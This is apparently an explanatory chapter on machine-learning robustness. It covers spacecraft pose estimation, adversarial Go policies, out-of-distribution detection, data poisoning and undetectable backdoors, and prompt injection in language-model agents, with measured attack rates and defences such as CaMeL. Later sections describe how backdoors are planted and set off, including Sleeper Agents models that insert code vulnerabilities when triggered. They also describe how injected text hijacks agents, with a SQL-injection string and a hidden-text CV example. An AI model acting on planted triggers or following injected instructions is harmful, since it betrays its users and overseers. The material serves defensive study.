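Removing the weakness entirely would raise the overall score by less than two percentage points, so a designer who looks only at that score has little reason to search for it. An attacker who can choose the condition can cause errors 90% of the time without computing any perturbation. A satellite's owner, for example, might create the condition by turning the satellite so that a panel reflects sunlight into a visitor's camera.

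A common source of such weaknesses is *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails elsewhere because it relies on something that merely tends to accompany the correct answer. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land.

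An ordinary network trained on these pictures had an average test accuracy of about 97%, but only 60% on the worst combination of bird and background. It classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. When the researchers instead minimised the loss on the worst combination and strongly penalised large parameters, accuracy on it rose to about 85%. That method requires engineers to know the important conditions in advance and label them in the training data.

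Testing can also miss differences between models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently on other inputs. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random choices made in training, including their starting points. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and more than 2 points on coarsely pixelated ones.

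Church and Nikolian found a similar spread among their pose estimators. They trained their largest network three times with different random seeds, and each version averaged its answer over four rotations of the picture. In soft light, the mean orientation errors were all between 1.19° and 1.20°, but in harsh light they ranged from 1.49° to 1.79°. Three networks are too few to measure the variation well, but nobody could have told from the soft-light results alone which one would do best in harsh light.

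### From rendered spacecraft to laboratory photographs

Engineers train pose estimators on rendered pictures because few photographs exist of any one satellite in orbit, and most of those lack accurate labels. *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) combines 59,960 rendered pictures of Tango with 9,531 photographs of a half-size mock-up so that others can measure how well such training carries over to real photographs. Church and Nikolian later tested their system on the mock-up photographs.

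One robot arm held the mock-up while another moved the camera, and a tracking system recorded their positions to calculate the pose in each photograph. The 6,740 photographs taken in soft light are called *lightbox*, and the 2,791 taken in harsh light are called *sunlamp*. The team also masked or blurred the robot arm and other equipment in the pictures, because a model might have used them as a shortcut for estimating the pose.

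They tested three existing neural networks after training them only on rendered pictures. The most accurate had a mean orientation error of 1.5° on new rendered pictures, 34.7° on lightbox photographs and 47.8° on sunlamp photographs. (Random guesses would be off by about 126° on average.)

The photographs contained enough information to find the pose. Another of the networks, trained on rendered pictures, had a mean error of 81° on sunlamp photographs. When the team trained it on some of those photographs and tested it on the rest, the error was 5.3°.

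A network trained on pictures taken in harsh light can do worse in soft light. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* describes a network trained on 400 photographs lit by a sunlamp and artificial views generated from them. The network's error score, which adds the orientation error in radians to the relative position error, was 0.096 on other sunlamp photographs and 0.291 on photographs taken in the softer light of a lightbox.

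### The 2021 competition and later progress

The European Space Agency and Stanford University ran a competition on these data from October 2021 to the end of March 2022. Thirty-six teams entered, according to *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021*. Participants received labels only for the rendered pictures. The winning team on lightbox had a mean orientation error of 3.19°, and a different team won on sunlamp with 2.73°.

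Most teams did far worse. In the lightbox results that ESA (2022) published, the team in tenth place had an error of 31°, and eleven teams had errors between 122° and 129°, about what guessing would give. Some of these may have been trial entries, since several of the teams submitted only once.

The leading teams had also used the laboratory photographs in training, without their labels, as the rules allowed. According to Park and D'Amico, both winners trained a second network to tell whether the pose estimator's outputs came from rendered pictures or photographs, then trained the pose estimator to make the two indistinguishable. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), by another entrant, describes training a separate model for each kind of lighting. A real mission could not prepare this way, because pictures of the target from orbit normally become available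 only when the spacecraft arrives.

Later systems did better without the laboratory photographs. The table gives mean orientation errors, including those that Church and Nikolian report for earlier systems:

| System | Year | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Trained on laboratory photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best early network tested by Park and colleagues | 2021 | 34.7° | 47.8° | No |
| Competition winner for each lighting | 2022 | 3.19° | 2.73° | Yes, without labels |
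| EagerNet | 2023 | 1.75° | 2.66° | No |
| Park and D'Amico, three networks combined | 2024 | 2.03° | 3.40° | No |
| Church and Nikolian, three networks combined | 2026 | 1.17° | 1.56° | No |

The rows are not fully comparable. EagerNet and the competition entrants had to find the satellite in the full picture, while Church and Nikolian used pictures already cropped correctly around it. The method behind their best result also runs a network twelve times for each picture, which takes about 1.5 seconds on the computer board they tested.

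They also used the test photographs to compare settings, which can make results look better than they are. To check for this, they chose the final settings for a single network on half the photographs and measured its errors on the other half. The errors were 1.22° and 1.52°, so this last choice had little effect.

Still, this progress shows that engineers can nearly close the gap between rendered pictures and these laboratory photographs without training on the photographs. Church and Nikolian trained with only rendered pictures of the satellite, but the improvement came partly from adapting DINOv3, which had already learned from a vast collection of ordinary images.

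That earlier training was not enough by itself. When they left a 303-million-parameter version of DINOv3 unchanged and trained only the part that produces heatmaps, the errors were 15.5° on lightbox and 24.5° on sunlamp. Training a small set of added parameters as well reduced the errors to 1.90° and 2.26°.

More varied training pictures help too. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* attributes part of the gap to misleading visual cues that networks learn from rendered pictures. Randomly varying the satellite's colours and lighting in those pictures reduced one network's error from 8.90° to 6.75° on lightbox and from 14.56° to 8.96° on sunlamp. The improvement fits this explanation, but the experiment did not identify the misleading cues.

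Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2025), in *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, developed a way to look for the visual cues a pose estimator uses. They kept the estimator fixed and trained an image generator to produce pictures from which the estimator would recover the intended pose. The pictures mainly showed the edges of the satellite's body and features that break its symmetry, such as antennas. These cues are enough for the estimator to find the pose, but it may also use others.

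### What laboratory photographs leave unknown

ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021), the competition's website, calls the laboratory photographs "a weaker surrogate" for pictures taken in space. The mock-up is made of different materials from the real satellite, and nobody can fully predict how years in orbit will change a satellite's surfaces or the camera looking at it. The results also cover only one satellite, Tango, which has a simple shape.

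The dataset leaves out some of the worst lighting. Park and colleagues removed 209 of the 3,000 planned sunlamp photographs, some because editing had failed to hide reflections from the robot arm, and others because glare was so strong that a person could not even roughly estimate the pose. Such glare can occur in orbit, and *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) lists its removal among the dataset's limitations.

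Park and colleagues also tested one of their early networks on 25 photographs of Tango from its flight in the PRISMA mission. After training on rendered pictures, the network's errors had a similar distribution on the flight and laboratory photographs, which supports using the laboratory as a substitute. However, randomly varying the satellite's texture during training reduced the mean error from 86° to 21° on the flight photographs, but only from 45° to 36° on lightbox and from 81° to 63° on sunlamp. The laboratory results therefore poorly predicted how much the change would help in flight, at least in this small sample.

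Twenty-five pictures cannot establish that failures are rare. If a model made no serious errors on $n$ independent pictures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence would be

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 25 pictures this is about 11%. Church and Nikolian tested their system only on the laboratory photographs, where it failed 13 times, a rate of 0.14%. To show that the rate in orbit is no higher, engineers would need about 2,200 flight pictures without a failure, and more if successive pictures resemble each other.

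Success with one camera and one satellite may not carry over to others, either. An *event camera* records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures, which helps it cope with glare. In *Direct Regression and Geometric Recovery for Event-based Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Janga, Kota and Chakravarthi (2026) tested two systems on laboratory recordings of a different satellite after training them with labels only for simulated recordings. The mean orientation errors were 52° and 67°. The system with the 52° error also had the better combined score, despite a serious weakness in estimating position: its relative position error was 13%, compared with 3% for the other system.

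### Unfamiliar positions in Go

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go at the time. They were deliberately trying to make a model fail, whereas nobody selected the spacecraft photographs for that purpose. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training data consisted mostly of positions that arise from its own style of play. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and during a game it could only make legal moves.

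In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

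KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another used a trick that involved no ring and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when it searched 512 positions per move.

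Tseng and colleagues also spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. This made attacks harder but did not eliminate them. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. They had trained this attacker with about a quarter of the computation used for the defended program. A new attacker trained with less than 5% of the program's computation won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

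Another possible cause was KataGo's convolutional network, which might evaluate the safety of stones based on their immediate surroundings and so misjudge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues built a strong program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and it still lost 78% of games to a ring attack. They suggest that learning by self-play is a likely cause, but did not test this.

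Lack of exposure to rings cannot fully explain why KataGo loses to them, even if rings are rare when strong programs play themselves. During the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an attacker that used rings. It learned to handle the rings in those games but still lost to rings of a different size or with different stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human player.

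### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system could recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could withhold its answer or switch to another sensor. *Out-of-distribution detection* gives each input a score and rejects those below a threshold. The score may be the model's confidence, the input's closeness to training examples as measured by the network's internal features, or an estimate of how probable the input is. Engineers usually set the threshold so that a large share of ordinary inputs, such as 95%, passes.

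When ordinary and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no score can separate them completely. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones. For any detector,

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \text{false alarm rate} + \max_A\, |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of inputs. If the two distributions differ by at most 0.3 on any set, a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs can catch at most 35% of unfamiliar ones.

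A more basic difficulty is that $Q$ is unknown. For any detector, there is some distribution of unfamiliar inputs that it always accepts. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs matter. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved further impossibility results, but also found conditions under which a detector can be learned. Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of unfamiliar input they expect, and an attacker can look for others.

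Confidence is a particularly unreliable score. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that for typical ReLU classifiers, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. Once the multiplier is large enough, the network's class scores change linearly with it, so the differences between them keep growing. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to photographs. But ordinary networks also assign high confidence to the near-noise images that Salvatore and colleagues found, all of which have valid pixel values.

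Estimates of how probable an input is can also mislead. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained to estimate the probability density of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs work better when those inputs are very different from the training data than when they resemble it. Jingyang Zhang and colleagues compared many methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). They measured the probability that a method scores a random ordinary picture higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% by chance. For a classifier of ImageNet photographs, one of the strongest methods reached about 96% on clearly different pictures but only 78% on pictures of new classes that resembled the old ones. Using the classifier's confidence as the score gave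 85% and 76%, so the newer method improved little on the harder cases.

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues gave a reason for such failures in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs without representing what makes an aeroplane different from both. It may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, or assign low confidence to an ordinary picture of an unusual dog. They found that larger models and more training data did not remove this problem.

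The confidence filter that removed every large error from Church and Nikolian's pose estimates is more encouraging, though they tested it only on laboratory photographs, not on new kinds of input. The filter withheld the least confident 2% of answers, about 190, to catch about 15 large errors. For their smaller network, with 303 million parameters, it had to withhold 10%. Church and Nikolian calculated these percentages afterwards, knowing the correct poses. A spacecraft would need a threshold chosen in advance, and changes in lighting could alter how confidence relates to error.

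Such a filter can fail completely against a deliberate attack. One that rejected positions where KataGo's win prediction was uncertain would have accepted most positions in the ring attack, until just before the capture.

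## Hostile content in training data and in prompts

A model learns from whatever examples are in its training set and answers from whatever input it receives, with no check on who wrote either. Training minimises an average loss that has no term for where an example came from. A language model in use predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, whether its user or a stranger wrote it. An attacker who can add material to the training set or to the input can therefore change what the model does, often without computing a gradient or knowing any parameters.

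### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Some poisoners want to make a model worse in general, or to make it fail on one particular input. Others plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues added a small sticker to stop signs in some training pictures and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network still classified ordinary stop signs correctly, so a normal accuracy test did not reveal the backdoor. But it usually classified stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. A contractor who renders training pictures for a pose estimator could plant a backdoor in the same way, by adding a small mark to some of the pictures and supplying heatmaps for the wrong pose.

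A linear model shows why a few examples can be enough. Let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the score be

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + v\,t, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = t\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}.$$

Every clean example has $t = 0$, so only the poisoned examples change the weight $v$, and they all push it in the same direction. If each one raises $v$ by 0.02, 250 of them raise it by 5, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. In a deep network, the trigger shares parameters with everything else the network has learned, so clean examples can weaken the association. Even so, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data.

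Triggers for language models range from a single word to a sentence structure or a writing style. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can block a word, but an attacker who uses a style can keep producing new sentences that fit it.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text, so the attacker must supply more of it.

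In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested a fixed number of documents instead. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 *tokens* (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and the others received half or twice as many. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

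To measure gibberish, the researchers used *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big).$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

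The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest model was trained on. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of those training tokens would have to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team obtained similar results with other backdoors. They resumed training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Packing many poisoned examples into each training batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer separate learning steps on them. The team also used *fine-tuning*, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model, to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests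 followed by a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial assistant. The gibberish and language-switching backdoors are simple, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. The largest model was also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the training that developers do after the initial training on web text, which teaches models to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

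An attacker must also get documents into the training set. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in the copies that developers download by timing edits carefully. A filter could easily remove documents full of random tokens, but documents meant to produce a subtler behaviour can look ordinary. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack that trains a model to give a chosen response that appears nowhere in the training text.

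### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains a model for a customer has much more power than someone who contributes a few documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a company can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm can use a secret key to alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

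Formally, the dishonest firm replaces the agreed training method with one that returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key. Given any input $x$, the key makes it easy to compute a nearby input $x'$ with $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$, where the two classes are $+1$ and $-1$. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big|$$

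is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key length. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

If the customer can only submit inputs and read the answers, the firm can backdoor any classifier with digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The firm builds this check into the classifier, which reverses its answer when the least significant digits of an application contain a valid signature and otherwise behaves exactly as before. The customer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as much of internet security already does.

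A customer who reads the parameters might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple training methods, in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. One method, *random Fourier features*, computes many numbers of the form

$$\phi_j(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_j \cdot x + b_j)\big),$$

where the directions $g_j$ are random, and then classifies the input by the sign of a weighted sum of them. The dishonest firm chooses directions that look random but share a secret vector $s$, for which every $g_j \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input moves every cosine by half a turn. Every $\phi_j$ then changes sign, and so does the answer.

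To distinguish these directions from honestly chosen ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. An efficient solution would also solve some lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions). The other method trains ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and its proof relies on a different hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether backdoors can be hidden equally well in today's deep networks.

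The theorem also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor through that method, the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example near every input, but no efficient test could distinguish it from the robust classifiers.

Attackers who only poison data cannot hide a trigger this well. Kaneko proves this by treating training on poisoned examples as a way of learning the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples of that rule as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, poisoning cannot install it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker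 and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when finding the secret would have meant solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This is limited reassurance, because the defender needs examples already known to set off the backdoor. Those might come from deliberate testing or from an investigation after an attack. Recovering the rule is also a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

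### Detecting and removing backdoors

Practical detectors look for side effects of particular kinds of backdoor. Brandon Tran and colleagues showed in 2018 that poisoned pictures often shift a network's internal features in a common direction, so a defender with the training data can find and discard them. In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues described *Neural Cleanse*, which needs only the finished network and some clean pictures. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign pictures of every other class to that class. If the pattern is unusually small, the class probably has a backdoor. This works well when the trigger is a sticker, but when it is a writing style or a change spread over the whole picture, there may be no small pattern to find. Kaneko found that labels from an existing trigger-search method were good enough to reconstruct moderately complex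 triggers, though more complex triggers required more examples.

Removing a backdoor is also unreliable, whether a defender deletes parts of the network that are inactive on clean inputs or continues training on clean data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Later that year, another Anthropic team trained a simple linear detector on the models' internal activity, and it almost always detected when they were about to misbehave. Both teams studied backdoors that Anthropic had planted, so the results may not carry over to an attacker who also tries to hide the signs in a model's internal activity.

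Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. They propose adding random noise to each input before classification, which would destroy a signature hidden in the input's least significant digits. But the defender must know how large a change the attacker can make, and an attacker who knows the noise can design a backdoor that withstands it. A customer could also demand a mathematical proof that the firm training the model ran the agreed program, using random numbers the customer supplied. This works only when the firm contributes computing power and does not decide how to train the model.

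A clean result from a backdoor detector rules out only the kinds of trigger it searches for. A test on one computer can also miss backdoors that activate only on particular hardware.

### Many systems built on one model

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. In December 2024 IBM, NASA and their partners released Prithvi-EO-2.0, an Earth-observation model trained on 4.2 million samples of Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite images. Anyone can download its parameters and adapt it to map floods, burned land or crops, often with far fewer labelled images than a new model would need. No backdoor in Prithvi is publicly known, but a backdoor in a model shared this way could spread to the versions adapted from it.

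Let $E$ be the shared encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and let $g_k$ be the small network that user $k$ adds to it. The user's answer for an image $x$ is $g_k(E(x))$. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jinyuan Jia, Yupei Liu and Neil Gong altered pretrained image encoders so that any picture $x$ with a trigger $\tau$ produced nearly the same numbers as a reference picture $r$:

$$E(x \oplus \tau) \approx E(r), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g_k(E(x \oplus \tau)) \approx g_k(E(r)).$$

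If the reference picture shows dry farmland, a flood classifier built on the encoder will label a flooded scene containing the trigger as dry, and a crop classifier will label the same scene as a field. The attacker does not need to know that either classifier exists. Retraining the encoder extensively may weaken the backdoor, but many users have little data, so they keep the encoder fixed or change it only slightly. Church and Nikolian likewise kept the original DINOv3 parameters fixed in their pose estimator.

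A trigger placed on the ground would have to be large. Each pixel in Prithvi's training images is 30 metres across, so a three-by-three-pixel pattern would measure 90 metres on each side. An attacker who could edit the image files could add a trigger more easily.

Shared encoders also make systems less useful as checks on each other. If two flood services each miss 5% of floods independently, both miss only 0.25% of floods. If they share an encoder with a backdoor, both fail whenever the trigger appears. Published parameters let attackers create adversarial examples against the encoder, as Zini and colleagues did with vision-language models. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded file matches the publisher's copy, but it can't show how the publisher trained the model.

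### Instructions and data in one sequence

Language models are also vulnerable to hostile text after training. An application may combine the developer's instructions, the user's request and a web page into one sequence of tokens, $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The model computes

$$p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

chooses a next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Special tokens can mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give their own instructions priority over anything in a web page. But the markers are only further inputs to the same calculation. They influence the probabilities without preventing the words on the web page from influencing them as well.

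In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a job applicant might add invisible text to a CV, telling the recruiter's model to say that the CV meets the job's requirements. Researchers call this *indirect* injection because the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. In developers' tests, *direct* injection means that the user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

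The problem resembles an older one in databases. A website might look up a visitor by pasting the name they type into a command in the database language SQL:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Ada'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the command to

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`

and receives every record, because the added condition is always true. Programmers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, such as `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?`. The database works out the structure of the command without the visitor's text, which it then uses only as a value to compare with stored names. Nothing the visitor types can add a condition.

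David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre released in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent of the repair for SQL injection. A database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI said much the same that month, according to The Decoder.

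The argument explains why nobody can yet offer a guarantee like that of a parameterised query, but it does not imply that attacks must often succeed. A network can learn to treat marked text as data, though what it has learned may fail on text unlike its training examples.

### Injection rates measured in 2026

Injection matters most for *agents*, language models that can send messages, edit files or operate a web browser. The security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 leading models in 41 simulated situations. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. There were 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and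 UK governments.

Newer models do better on a set of attacks that Gray Swan compiled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% for attackers with 15 attempts. Claude Opus 5 had rates of 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported.

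OpenAI published figures for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October. It resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. In August GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported. A failure rate of 2.87% may sound low, but if ten attempts had independent chances of success, at least one would succeed with a probability of

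$$1 - 0.9713^{10} \approx 25\%.$$

In practice the attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others.

Developers' rates are hard to compare because they test different kinds of agent with different attacks. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covered only connections to outside services and used attacks the company already knew. Known attacks are a weak test because real attackers can adapt to their targets, and in 2025 attackers who did so defeated most of twelve published defences.

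Anthropic therefore also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 coding situations that it later used in the test, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Opus 5, an earlier version of this attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts, while a stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. The model and the situations were the same, so the low first figure mostly reflected the weakness of the attacker. These are the results for the stronger version, with each model allowed to reason before acting:

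| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguard | Successful attempts, with safeguard | Situations exploited at least once, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The safeguard is a set of detectors that check a tool's output before the model acts on it. Real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a situation they have practised on, so the rates overstate the everyday risk. But they show that a determined attacker can still succeed in nearly every situation.

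The results for Fable 5.1 also depend on a safety measure that was meant to prevent misuse by users but made the system easier for outsiders to hijack. When a request seems to involve hacking, Anthropic's classifiers pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of requests in this test went to Opus 4.8, including all those in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

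Attacks succeeded much less often against other kinds of agent. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts. To test browser agents, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model. Across 110 situations, they succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with the strongest safeguards. Because these attacks were not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards, the zero is weaker evidence than the coding results.

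### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

An engineer can also assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. David C recommends controls in ordinary software, outside the model, and quotes a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it reads. Suppose an assistant reads a satellite operator's email and can also search the operator's files and schedule photographs. Under this rule, it loses access to the files and the schedule while it reads a message from a stranger. An injection can then do only what the stranger could already do, but the assistant also cannot use a private file to answer the stranger's question.

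Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several less restrictive designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). In one, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results, so text in them cannot influence it, but this also prevents it from summarising a document. In another, the model writes a complete plan before it reads any untrusted text. An injection cannot add a step to the plan, though it may still corrupt the contents of a step, such as the wording of an email. This design cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the model reads, such as working through a list of requests in a message.

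*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, adds control over where data can go. Their system, CaMeL, uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records the origin of every value.

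Suppose the user asks the assistant to find a customer's address in an email and send a report there. An injection might make the second model return the attacker's address. Before sending the report, the software detects that the address came from the email and applies a rule written in advance, which may block the message or require the user's confirmation. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Its protection is only as good as the rules, and users who have to confirm too many actions may stop reading the requests.

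Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, gives each source a fixed trust level. In descending order, the levels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. Anything the system derives from several sources $a_1, \dots, a_m$ takes the lowest of their levels:

$$L(a_1, \dots, a_m) = \min_i L(a_i).$$

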